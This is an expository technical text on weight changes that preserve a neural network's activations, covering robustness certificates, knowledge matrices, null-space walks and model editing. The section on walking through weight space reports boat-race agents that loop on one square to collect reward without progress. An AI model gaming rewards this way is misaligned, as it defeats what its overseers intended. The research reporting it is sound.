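They tested the theorem on a five-layer leaky ReLU network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one input, they chose a target output that barely swapped the top two classes and calculated the smallest change in each layer that would produce it. They then trained one layer at a time to flip the predicted class, with a penalty λ on the size of the change. The table gives the norms of the changes.

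| Layer | Calculated minimum | Trained, λ = 1 | Trained, λ = 100 | Trained, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 (flipped) | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 (flipped) | 0.126 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 (flipped) | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 (flipped) | 0.110 (flipped) | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 (flipped) | 0.112 (flipped) | 0.091 |

All seven successful flips needed more than the calculated minimum, and the two closest came within 7% of it. This agrees with the theorem but is a slightly different test, because the minimum applies to one chosen output, and a different output with the same predicted class might need a smaller change.

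Language models do not satisfy the invertibility assumption, so Evans and Tanner replace the inverse with an approximation based on derivatives at the current weights. They call this a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. For the language model Phi-2, the analysis suggests that smaller changes are enough to alter the output when they are made in later layers.

### A bound from the margin

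When several layers change together, Evans and Tanner fall back on a cruder bound. A classifier gives each class a score, and its margin γ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, a number such that moving all the weights by a distance s moves the scores on x by at most Ls. Then any change Δθ that alters a correct prediction must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

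The smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the correct score by γ/2 and raises its rival by γ/2. This moves the score vector a distance of γ/√2, which requires a weight change of norm at least γ/(√2 L). For example, with a margin of γ = 3 and L = 10, no weight change of norm below 0.212 can alter the prediction.

This bound needs no inverse and applies to any architecture, but its quality depends on L. A deep network's output contains products of weights from different layers, so if several layers can change without limit, no finite L works for all of those changes. L must hold throughout the region considered, and estimating it from derivatives at the trained weights, as Evans and Tanner do for larger networks, does not guarantee that it does.

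An experiment compared the bound with actual weight changes in a ten-layer network without nonlinearities. After one training point was relabelled, either a single layer or layers 1 to k together were retrained, with a penalty on the distance the weights moved. The total change needed fell as more layers took part. When only one layer was retrained, the change was largest for the first layer, dropped sharply for the second, and then rose gradually with depth before falling again at the last. No change violated the bound, and the bound followed a similar trend across the layers.

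### Some changes or all changes

"The weights can move by 1 without affecting the output" can mean that some change of size 1 has no effect, or that no change up to size 1 has any effect. With a Frobenius budget of 1 on the example's first layer, some changes use the whole budget and leave the output at 6, while others change it to anything from 1.5 to 13.0.

The exact output almost never stays the same under every weight change within a given radius. If a neuron is on and affects the output, adding even a tiny multiple of z to its weights changes that output. A guarantee that covers every change within the radius therefore has to be weaker, for example that the predicted class stays the same.

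Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, looked for guarantees of this kind. They let each weight change by at most ε and, for a single input, look for the largest ε at which the correct class always keeps the highest score. Finding this ε exactly is too slow, so they enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the resulting bounds through to the scores. They then use bisection to find the largest ε for which the lower bound on the correct class's score stays above the upper bounds on the others. This value is a lower bound on the true limit.

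In a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, the certified radius was 0.0083 for the last layer, 0.0003 for the ninth, 0.000026 for the eighth and 0.000002 for the seventh. Weng and colleagues explain that the bounds loosen as they pass through more layers. An existing method for making the network misclassify chosen images moved the weights in these layers by at most 0.042 to 0.073. That method doesn't necessarily find the smallest harmful change, so the true limits lie somewhere between the certified radii and these larger values.

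More recent work certifies performance on a whole task. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest connected region of weights around a trained network in which every network meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Moving the weights back into this region after any later update makes that update safe. Finding the largest region exactly is intractable, so they search among boxes and related shapes called zonotopes. The guarantee covers average performance over a data distribution, not performance on any individual input, and it holds with high probability because they estimate the average from a finite sample.

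### Why guarantees are hard to compute

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains part of the difficulty by proving that it is ∀ℝ-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's output stays in a safe region for every choice of weights in a box. This means the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. The result holds even for a single fixed input and very narrow boxes, so tighter limits on the weights do not make the general problem easy.

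The problem is difficult because it involves products of unknowns. Standard exact verifiers treat the weights as constants and the input as unknown, so the equations within each activation pattern are linear. If the weights are unknown too, a weight in one layer multiplies an activation that depends on earlier weights. Wurm shows that this makes verification hard even for networks with no nonlinearity, although the corresponding questions about unknown inputs are easy for those networks.

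The activation-preserving set avoids this problem because its activations are all known numbers, and a single forward pass can check whether a network belongs to it.

Wurm's proof requires some stored weights to appear in two places in the network, as in convolutional layers. The complexity is still open for a network in which every connection has its own weight and each weight has a separate limit.

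*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers the standard problem of checking a fixed network on all inputs in a region. It shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight. A little noise is therefore not a general remedy, and the difficulty is not limited to finely tuned networks. The result is about the worst starting networks, and typical trained ones may be easier.

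### When preservation is only approximate

Small errors in one layer spread to the next. Let e_l be the distance between the new and original activations of layer l, and let r_l = ‖ΔW_l z_(l-1)‖, which is zero for a change that exactly preserves the preactivations. The preactivation changes by

(W_l + ΔW_l)(z′_(l-1) − z_(l-1)) + ΔW_l z_(l-1),

where z′_(l-1) is the new layer input. The first term passes on the error from the previous layer, and the second adds a new one. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so

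e_l ≤ ‖W_l + ΔW_l‖ · e_(l-1) + r_l, starting from e_0 = 0,

with the spectral norm of the new weight matrix. The last layer has no ReLU, but the same bound holds for its output.

If every r_l is zero, the total error is zero however large the changes are. Otherwise, large changes are risky because even a change that adds no error itself can amplify errors from earlier layers. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of 0.001. If all the new matrices have spectral norm 1, the output error is at most 0.01. The bound rises to about 1 if the norms are 2, and to more than a million if they are 10. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may be smaller because they partly cancel or because inactive neurons block them.

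The exact set is unbounded, but a computer can use only a bounded part of it because rounding makes some error unavoidable. Standard 32-bit numbers have a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10^(−8), so a preserving change of length 10^8 can leave an error of roughly 6‖z‖ in a preactivation that should not have moved.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) use a similar layer-by-layer argument in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* to bound how much the gap between two class scores can change. Each weight in layer l can change by at most ε_l. This can change a preactivation by at most ε_l times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs, a maximum reached when every weight changes by ε_l and all the changes push the preactivation in the same direction. To get their bound, they multiply this maximum by norms of the later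 weight matrices and sum the results over all layers.

For a neuron with 4,096 inputs of size 1, the worst change moves the preactivation by 4,096ε. Changes of ±ε with random signs typically move it by about 64ε. If all the inputs are positive, and half the weights rise by ε while the other half fall by ε, the preactivation doesn't move, although every weight has moved as far as it can.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

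Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution will be near a trained network and behave like it. They use this probability to measure how much of the weight space behaves like that network, which distance and dimension do not show.

They count two networks as behaving similarly if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' output probabilities, averaged over the inputs in a held-out dataset, is below 0.01 nats. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The hidden activations don't have to match. The neighbourhood consists of the points that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights while staying below this limit.

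Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of the region within the limit by picking random directions and searching along each one for the distance at which the network exceeds the limit. In a space with millions of dimensions, the few directions in which the region extends unusually far account for nearly all its volume, and a random sample almost never includes them. This simple estimate is therefore usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by sampling more heavily in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, using statistics that the training algorithm already stores.

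The estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model, used 20 text sequences containing 10,926 tokens (words or parts of words). The estimated probability was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a one followed by 360 million zeros. According to the paper, it is still unclear how close such estimates are to the true values. In its experiments, the estimated volume generally shrank during training, and an image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly ended up with a smaller volume than a normal one.

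They use the initialisation distribution instead of ordinary volume because some neighbourhoods have infinite ordinary volume. In their dataset of handwritten digits, for instance, several pixels are blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to those pixels can change freely.

For a single input, the set of weights that exactly preserves the activations usually has zero volume, because each equation the weights must satisfy removes a dimension. Allowing a small tolerance around every preactivation gives the set infinite ordinary volume in any network with at least two inputs per layer.

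One input constrains the weights only weakly, as a rough calculation shows. The digit classifier from the previous section has 668,672 weights and 1,034 neurons. If randomly drawn weights have a 1% chance of giving each neuron the right preactivation, within the tolerance, on its original layer input, the chance that all the neurons match is 1 in 10^2,068, or about 0.003 decimal digits per weight. The estimate for Pythia 31M is roughly 12 digits per weight. The comparison is only indicative because the networks and criteria differ, but matching every neuron on one input leaves far more of the weight space available than matching the output probabilities over thousands of tokens.

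## What the altered network does on other inputs

However far a network's weights move within the activation-preserving set of x, its behaviour on x stays the same. Its output on another input x′ may stay the same or change enormously.

In the example network, adding (20, −10) to the first neuron's weights leaves the output on x = (1, 2) at 6. On x′ = (1, 0), the original hidden activations are (1, 1), so the output is 2 · 1 + 5 · 1 = 7. The altered first neuron has weights (21, −9) and an activation of 21, so the output becomes 2 · 21 + 5 · 1 = 47.

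### The cost of separating two inputs

Let z and z′ be the vectors that a layer receives on x and x′. Split z′ into a part along z and a remainder r that is perpendicular to z:

z′ = αz + r, with α = (z · z′)/‖z‖².

A change with ΔW z = 0 shifts the layer's preactivation on x′ by

ΔW z′ = αΔW z + ΔW r = ΔW r.

The part of z′ parallel to z therefore does not affect the result. In the example, α = 1/5 and r = (0.8, −0.4). The shift is (20, −10) · (0.8, −0.4) = 20, which takes the first neuron from 1 to 21.

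Suppose someone wants to shift the preactivation on x′ by a chosen vector u without affecting the preactivation on x. If r is not zero, the smallest change that does this is

ΔW = u rᵀ/‖r‖², with norm ‖u‖/‖r‖.

This works because rᵀz = 0 and rᵀz′ = ‖r‖². No smaller change works, because every solution must map r to u, so its spectral norm is at least ‖u‖/‖r‖. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the same bound applies to it.

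The length ‖r‖ is the distance from z′ to the line through the origin and z, which equals ‖z′‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between z and z′. If the preactivation on x were free to change, Evans and Tanner's minimum would apply, and the smallest weight change would have norm ‖u‖/‖z′‖. Preserving the preactivation on x therefore multiplies the minimum norm by 1/sin θ.

| Angle between z and z′ | Cost compared with no preservation |
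|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0 times |
| 60° | 1.2 times |
| 30° | 2.0 times |
| 10° | 5.8 times |
| 1° | 57 times |

Separating two inputs takes a large weight change when they are close together and usually a small one when they are far apart. In the example, raising the first neuron's preactivation by 1 takes a change of norm 1.12 on (1, 0), but 11.2 on (1.1, 2), which is much closer to x. Equivalently, a preserving change of norm at most ε in a layer can shift its preactivations on x′ by at most ε‖r‖. A random preserving change of norm ε typically produces a much smaller shift, about ε‖r‖/√(d − 1) in a layer with d inputs, because most of it lies in directions that are also perpendicular to r.

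The effect of a preserving change on another input depends on that input's distance from the line through the origin and z, not on its distance from z. For example, (100, 200) is far from (1, 2) but lies on the same line through the origin, so a change to the first layer that preserves the preactivations on (1, 2) also preserves them on (100, 200). Two ReLU networks without biases that agree on x also agree on every positive multiple of x, because scaling the input by a positive factor scales both outputs by the same factor. This need not hold for networks with biases. With the appended 1, the inputs become (1, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 1), which are not parallel, and the second is 0.91 away from the line through the origin and the first.

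The angle also varies from layer to layer. In the example, the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 0) are 63° apart, but the hidden activations they produce, (3, 0) and (1, 1), are 45° apart. After a ReLU, two activation vectors are at most 90° apart because none of their entries is negative.

For a neuron that is off on x, the weight change needed can be smaller than the formula gives, because the neuron's preactivation on x may change as long as it stays at or below zero. For example, adding (1, 0) to the second neuron's weights raises its preactivation on (1, 0) from 1 to 2. Its preactivation on x rises from −1 to 0, so the neuron stays off. This change has norm 1, while the smallest change that has the same effect on (1, 0) and keeps the preactivation on x fixed has norm 1.12.

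When several layers change, their effects on x′ interact, although their effects on x are independent. The example network, altered earlier in three places, has hidden weights (21, −9) and (1000, −501) and output weights (2, −70). Its output on x is still 6. On (1, 0), the three alterations made separately give outputs of 47, 5,002 and −68, but together they give 2 · 21 − 70 · 1000 = −69,958. Changing the first layer alters what the second layer receives on x′, so the formula for the second layer has to use the new z′.

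### The slope at the original input

Very close to x, the remainder r is tiny, and so is the difference between the two networks' outputs. But the difference can grow quickly as the input moves away from x, because a weight change that preserves the activations at x usually alters the network's derivative there.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant:

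f(x′) = Jx′ + c.

The matrix J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input entries. Only the first neuron of the example network is on at x = (1, 2), so J is that neuron's output weight times its incoming weights, 2 · (1, 1) = (2, 2), and c is 0. After the change, J is 2 · (21, −9) = (42, −18). Both networks output 6 at x, since 2 + 4 = 6 and 42 − 36 = 6. At (1.1, 2), the original network outputs 6.2 and the altered one outputs 10.2.

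The two slopes agree along x but differ in other directions. A small step of t(2, −1) changes the original output by 2t and the altered output by 102t. The altered network is therefore 51 times as sensitive to a disturbance in that direction, although every activation on x is the same.

Comparing J and c before and after a change reveals differences like this one, but not all of them. If the second neuron's output weight changes from 5 to −70, J at x is still (2, 2), because that neuron is off at x and nearby. The neuron is on at (1, 0), where the output drops from 7 to −68.

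### Knowledge matrices

Armenta studies a record of this kind called the knowledge matrix. For ReLU networks it is

M(x) = [J diag(x) | c],

which means that column i of J is multiplied by the input entry x_i, and c is added as a last column. Each row adds up to one output. In the example, M(x) is (2, 4 | 0) before the change and (42, −36 | 0) after it, and both rows add up to 6. For a network that sorts 224 × 224 colour images into 1,000 classes, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns.

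Armenta proves that arbitrarily small weight changes can preserve every preactivation, every activation and the output on x while changing the knowledge matrix. The proof gives two constructions, which suit different architectures:

- **Changing the first layer.** Add t to all of one neuron's incoming weights and subtract t times the sum of the input entries from its bias. The neuron's preactivation on x stays the same, but its slope changes. This requires a neuron whose weights can change separately from those of other neurons, which rules out convolutional first layers.
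- **Changing the last layer.** Add to one row of the output weights a vector perpendicular to the last hidden activations. This works for standard image classifiers such as ResNet-152, as long as the derivatives of those activations are not all parallel to the activations themselves. It fails in the example at x, because only one hidden neuron is on there.

If x has no zero entries and no neuron is on the point of switching on or off, two ReLU networks, even with different architectures, have the same knowledge matrix at x exactly when they compute the same function in some neighbourhood of x. Networks with the same knowledge matrix can have different activations, and vice versa, as the networks from the first section show. At (2, 1), the original network and the one with swapped neurons both have the matrix (6, −1 | 0), although their activations differ. The shifted network has the same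 activations as the original but the matrix (8, −3 | 0).

The matrix leaves several things undetermined:

- **Slopes at zero entries.** If x_i = 0, column i is zero whatever the derivative is, so the matrix does not show how the network responds to a pixel that is black in x.
- **The weights.** ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x) and 1.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(x) are two ways of computing 3 ReLU(x) with two hidden neurons. They have the same knowledge matrix at every input, but no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one network into the other.
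- **The function further away.** The matrix describes the network only until some neuron switches.

An experiment with three ImageNet classifiers shows how limiting the last point can be. For 54 combinations of image and target class, Armenta used the local linear function to calculate the smallest change to the image that should make the target class score higher than the original class. All 54 changes were large enough to switch neurons, and none of them made the target class score higher in the real network.

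For ReLU networks, the matrix contains the same information as the gradients of the outputs with respect to the inputs and biases, so standard software can compute it with one backward pass per output. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the general definition replaces each neuron's derivative with the ratio of its activation to its preactivation. The rows still add up to the outputs, but the matrix no longer gives the true gradients.

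The knowledge matrix is a more complete record than the last hidden activations, but that does not necessarily make it a better detector. When Armenta tested several ways of spotting images manipulated to fool a classifier, the last hidden activations outperformed the knowledge matrix on all 16 types of attack. The activations scored 0.918 on average and the matrix 0.798, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

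### Noise as a test of hidden differences

Adding noise can reveal differences between networks that agree on their training data. Braun and colleagues calculated its effect exactly for two-layer linear networks, which compute W_2W_1x. They distinguished four types of solution. The broadest includes all weight settings that fit the data as well as possible, and the other three also minimise some norm.

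| Solution type | What it minimises | Hidden activations on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General | only the error | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the norm of W_2W_1 | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | the norms of the hidden activations and W_2 | fixed up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | the norms of W_1 and W_2 | fixed up to rotation and reflection |

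One simulation used random walks of 100 steps among solutions for a network with six inputs, 16 hidden neurons, two outputs and four training examples. The fit to the training data never changed, but a linear decoder that could read the correct answers from the hidden activations at the start of a walk soon stopped working.

For random noise of variance σ² in the inputs, the expected error is

(σ²/2) · ‖W_2W_1‖² + constant,

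so the least-squares solutions are the most robust. They do not respond at all to input directions that are missing from the training data. Their hidden activations are still almost arbitrary, because the formula depends only on the product W_2W_1.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. If X is the matrix whose columns are the P training inputs, then with suitably scaled noise the expected error is

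(1/2P) · (‖W_1X‖² + ‖W_2‖² + constant).

Noise in W_2 does more damage when the hidden activations W_1X are large, and noise in W_1 does more damage when W_2 is large. The minimum representation-norm solutions are therefore the most robust. They all have the same similarities between hidden activations, which the training data determines.

However, a first-layer change with ΔW_1X = 0 leaves both W_1X and W_2 unchanged, so it does not affect this expected error under weight noise. Such a change can make the network respond in almost any way to directions that the training inputs do not contain. Robustness to weight noise on the training data therefore restricts the hidden activations on that data without restricting the function elsewhere. Robustness to input noise does restrict the function elsewhere, but it leaves the hidden activations unrestricted. If the training inputs are uncorrelated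 and have equal variance in every direction, robustness to both kinds of noise selects the solutions with the smallest weights.

Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ReLU networks for handwritten digits. They trained networks from eight random starting points and rewrote each one in four ways that preserved its outputs on the training images. Weight noise raised the test error faster in networks with rescaled neurons, duplicated neurons or extra neurons that had no effect on the output. Duplication did less harm than the other two because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Changes in unseen input directions, which had made the networks vulnerable to input noise, did not affect how fast weight noise raised the error.

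With almost no noise, none of the four alterations raised the test error, probably because new images from the same source contain few of the unseen directions. A low error on such images is therefore weak evidence that the weights are unaltered.

### Walking through weight space

The networks in these examples are small or simple. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed a way to search for alternatives around a larger trained network. They choose a set of probes and define a loss L(θ), which is half the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks on those probes. At the original weights, both L and its gradient are zero, so a small step δ in the weights raises the loss by about

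½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Directions in which H is almost zero barely affect the outputs on the probes. With a single probe x, they would include every weight change that preserves the preactivations on x.

The method takes a short step in these flat directions, then a few ordinary gradient steps to reduce any loss that has built up. If the loss is still above a ceiling, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. It keeps recalculating the flat directions because they change as the weights move. Each step can be aimed at a goal, such as making the hidden activations as different as possible from the original ones. Only the outputs on the probes have to match, so the weights stay close to a set that preserves the network's outputs on many inputs but not necessarily its hidden activations.

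Huang and colleagues applied this to ViT-S, an image classifier with 22 million weights, using 512 photographs of places as probes. Matching 1,000 class scores on each photograph imposes 512,000 equations, only about 2% of the number of weights. Although the walk moved the weights by just 1.3% of their norm, it left the hidden activations less similar to the original network's than those of seven other trained models and even an untrained network, on a measure that ignores rotations and overall scaling. Random weight noise that caused the same loss of accuracy as the walk did left the similarity above 0.98, so damage to the network does not explain the difference.

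On images that were not among the probes, the altered network behaved much like the original:

- Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell by less than one percentage point.
- On ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three harder test sets, including one of sketches, the two networks mostly made mistakes on the same images. This agreement scored about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
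- The altered network generally agreed with the original at least as well as networks whose final training stage the researchers had repeated with a different random seed.

The altered and original networks agreed less often as the images became less like the probes. In walks aimed at a different similarity measure, they predicted the same class for about 85% of ordinary photographs but about 60% of sketches. Using more probes better preserved the network's behaviour on other images.

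Matching the full outputs also mattered. In a separate comparison with the same change in the hidden activations, walks that matched all 512,000 scores kept 99.3% of the predictions on the probes, while walks that held only the average classification loss constant kept 79.3%.

The changes were easier to interpret in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations from each step to the next. Huang and colleagues trained networks with 64 neurons to remember three binary values, and the networks stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable pattern of activations. After one walk, the stable patterns were gone, and the activations kept drifting within eight separate regions while the output stayed correct.

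The altered networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary sequences, but they failed in different ways on unusual ones. As input signals got weaker, two of the three altered networks made errors before the original did. Stronger signals disrupted only one, and long gaps between signals exposed a weaker memory in another.

The altered network can also do better than the original on unfamiliar inputs. In one simulated task, an artificial fly had to follow a smell to its source. Here the walk preserved an estimate of the reward instead of the network's outputs. The altered network succeeded in some trials with a sparse smell or noisy wind, where the original always failed. When the wind changed direction partway through, its success rate was more than double the original's.

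A network can also behave worse while earning the same reward. In a simulated boat race, all ten trained networks drove the boat around the track as intended. The researchers then searched for networks that behaved differently but earned the same reward. Three of the ten searches ended with a boat that moved on and off a single square, collecting points without making progress.

### Does training ever reach these networks?

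Ordinary training might never produce most of these alternatives. If so, two trained networks that agree on x might be far more alike on other inputs than the size of the activation-preserving set suggests.

There is good evidence that training concentrates on a small subset of regular solutions. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI models should learn to generate network weights, draws this conclusion from earlier experiments. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a version of it for networks with one hidden layer. Under noisy gradient descent, the neurons' incoming weights and biases line up along a finite number of directions determined by the data. A limited number of neurons can then compute the same function, however wide the network is.

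*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) studied the paths that networks take during training. Even for a network with 2.2 million weights, two to four directions were enough to reconstruct the path and keep 95% of the final accuracy. Keeping 99% sometimes took more than 30 directions.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 recurrent networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. The networks differed in random seed and in the scale of their initial weights, but all of them found essentially the same solution. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised similarity to a network they had already trained, new networks solved the task differently, using oscillating activity. Across their tasks, some of these alternative solutions did better than the standard one under difficult or unfamiliar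 conditions.

But similar solutions do not require similar weights. Even a training path that moves in only a few directions begins at random initial weights, and different starting points can lead to distant endpoints. Huang and colleagues trained memory networks independently and found that the networks were far apart in weight space, although their hidden activations were very similar.

As an earlier section showed, plain gradient descent on a single input x leaves the first layer's weights at their random initial values in every direction perpendicular to x. Those values affect the network's activations on other inputs. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would gradually remove them. Training on varied data would also constrain many of them.

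The alternatives are stable under further training. Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the altered memory networks for 8,000 steps. The weights settled close to where the walk had left them and moved no closer to the original network, and the altered internal activity persisted.

The objection is therefore strongest when both networks come from ordinary training on similar data. In that case, the size of the activation-preserving set is a poor guide to how different the networks are likely to be. The objection is much weaker when someone has deliberately chosen or edited the weights, because it no longer matters how often training would produce such a network. In the ViT-S experiment, changing the weights by only 1.3% was enough to produce hidden activations unlike those of any trained model in the comparison.

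## Holding many activations fixed: batches, prompts and model editing

Preserving a network's activations on one input constrains its weights only weakly, but people who edit a trained model usually want to preserve its behaviour on many inputs. Each additional input adds constraints, and with enough inputs a layer's weights cannot change.

### Several inputs at once

Run a network on n inputs and write the n vectors that one layer receives as the columns of a matrix Z. A weight change preserves that layer's preactivations on all n inputs exactly when

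ΔW Z = 0.

Every row of ΔW must be perpendicular to every column of Z. If the layer takes d-dimensional inputs, each row keeps d − rank(Z) degrees of freedom, so an input whose vector is a linear combination of the others' adds no constraint. The projector from the single-input case becomes I − ZZ†, where Z† is the pseudoinverse of Z.

In the example network, preserving the trace on both (1, 2) and (1, 0) gives a Z of rank 2 in the first layer, which has only two inputs, so no change to that layer preserves all the preactivations. If only the activations must be preserved, the second neuron's weights can still change, because that neuron is off on (1, 2). Its weights must satisfy w_1 = 1 for the input (1, 0) and w_1 + 2w_2 ≤ 0 for (1, 2), so w_2 can be any number up to −0.5. The hidden activations (3, 0) and (1, 1) are linearly independent, which fixes both output weights.

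The preserving set for several inputs is the intersection of the sets for each input alone, so it is still convex and a product with one factor per layer. For the digit classifier with 668,672 weights, the table shows how quickly this set shrinks as inputs are added, if the layer inputs are as independent as possible and every preactivation must stay the same.

| Inputs preserved | Dimensions left | Share of all dimensions |
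|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667,638 | 99.85% |
| 100 | 565,272 | 84.5% |
| 512 | 139,264 | 20.8% |
| 784 | 0 | 0% |

Real images leave more freedom than this, because the weights attached to pixels that are black in every image can take any value. A ReLU neuron that is on for only half of the inputs also has to satisfy only half as many equations, plus inequalities for the other inputs.

### Patches and tokens

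One input can supply many columns of Z. In a convolutional layer, each patch of the image is a column, so a varied photograph can fix all 27 weights of a 3 × 3 colour filter. In an image of one colour, all the patches are identical if the filter stays inside the border, so the rank of Z is 1 and 26 dimensions remain free. In an image of horizontal stripes, the three pixel columns of every patch are identical, so the rank is at most 9.

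Later convolutional layers, by contrast, often have more weights per filter than patches. A 3 × 3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608 weights, but an image that has shrunk to 7 × 7 positions supplies only 49 patches, so at least 4,559 dimensions of the filter remain free. The same photograph can therefore fix a network's first filters completely while leaving its last ones almost unconstrained.

In a transformer, each weight matrix acts on one vector per token. If the vectors have 4,096 entries, a 20-token prompt leaves each row of the matrix at least 4,076 dimensions in which it can change without altering the outputs, while a prompt of several thousand tokens could leave none. Before the first attention layer, copies of the same token usually have the same vector, so repeats add no new constraints and the rank of the set of vectors is at most the number of distinct tokens. In later layers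 the copies differ because attention has added information from each one's context.

In most language models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Extending a prompt therefore leaves the earlier vectors unchanged and adds new columns to Z, so the preserving set can shrink but never grow. The length of an input mostly determines how much preserving its activations constrains a language model.

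### Queries and keys

The attention mechanism needs separate treatment, because some of its matrices act only in pairs. In the notation of Sarangi and colleagues, an attention head has a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and the score between tokens i and j is

z_iᵀ M z_j, with M = QKᵀ/√k,

where k is the number of columns of Q and K. A softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to average information from the tokens. The value and output matrices, which determine that information, also enter only as a product.

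For any invertible k × k matrix G, replacing Q with QG and K with K(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves M unchanged, so the head's output does not change on any input. With k = 128, this gives 16,384 dimensions of equivalent weights per head. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. In those models, only a G that commutes with the rotations works, which leaves 128 dimensions.

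Whether such a change preserves the execution trace depends on what the trace records. If it includes the query and key vectors, Q and K must each satisfy their own version of ΔW Z = 0. For a 20-token prompt and 128-dimensional query and key vectors, that is 2 · 20 · 128 = 5,120 equations per head. If only the attention weights have to match, there are 190 equations per head, because the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, the second token has one free attention weight, the third has two, and so on. On a one-token prompt, the query and key matrices have no effect on the output.

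Preserving only the attention weights also costs the set its convexity, as preserving only the output did, because Q and K multiply each other.

### How many directions activations occupy

Computing d − rank(Z) from many layer inputs is nearly useless in practice for measuring how free a trained model's weights are. The coordinates of real activations are almost never exactly linearly dependent, so once there are more vectors than dimensions, the rank usually equals the width and the null space contains only zero.

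The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 0.1) have exact rank 2, although they point in nearly the same direction. A numerical rank counts only the directions in which the vectors extend further than some cutoff, and here most cutoffs would give 1. But the result depends on the cutoff and on which quantity is compared with it.

Published measurements for language models differ enormously for this reason:

- **About 1 direction.** *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) found an effective rank of 1.06 out of 1,024 in an intermediate layer, using a count that weights directions by their share of the variance. A single massive activation carried 99.5% of the total. Rescaling every token's vector to a common size raised the count to 309.
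- **Under 60 directions.** In a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counted 57 and 59 directions above a cutoff of 0.01 at two depths. The activations came from just 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one vector, the count could not have exceeded 200.
- **Most directions.** *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) collected 10 million vectors per activation type from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs. It was about 90% for feed-forward outputs and for the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to.

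The measurements are easier to reconcile when we consider the whole spectrum. For feed-forward activations, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) modelled the variance in the k-th largest direction as proportional to k^(−α), with α around 1.1 to 1.3 for models such as LLaMA. With α = 1.2, about 46 directions have at least 1% of the variance of the largest one, and about 2,150 have at least 0.01% of it. This curve falls smoothly, so it has no natural cutoff. It also explains how 30 directions could account for 40 to 90% of the variability in the six models in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), which were about 5,000 dimensions wide, while the remaining thousands of directions still had some variance.

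The low-variance directions also matter for the model's predictions. In GPT-2, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of 768 directions held 90% of the variance after the third block. Keeping only 64 directions, with about 99% of the variance, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 524. Keeping 256, with about 99.9%, still raised it to 145. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a similar test at GPT-2's final layer, where keeping 32 directions raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

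These experiments altered activations, but their results also apply to weight changes. If P projects a layer's input onto its small directions, deleting those directions has the same effect on that layer as adding −WP to its weights W. This change lies entirely in the null space as defined by a numerical cutoff. In the middle of GPT-2, the deletion also affects later layers through the residual stream, so it corresponds to changing many matrices at once. A low numerical rank therefore does not mean the weights can change freely in the remaining directions.

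### Projecting an update into the null space

Researchers first exploited ΔW Z = 0 in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in succession and training on a new one tends to overwrite the old ones. The basic method modifies each weight update so that it has little or no effect on earlier inputs:

1. Run the trained network on the inputs to protect, and record every vector that the layer receives. These are the columns of Z.
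2. Compute C = ZZᵀ, the uncentred covariance matrix. It has only d rows and columns, however many vectors there are. Since vᵀCv = ‖Zᵀv‖², a vector v satisfies Cv = 0 exactly when it is perpendicular to every column of Z.
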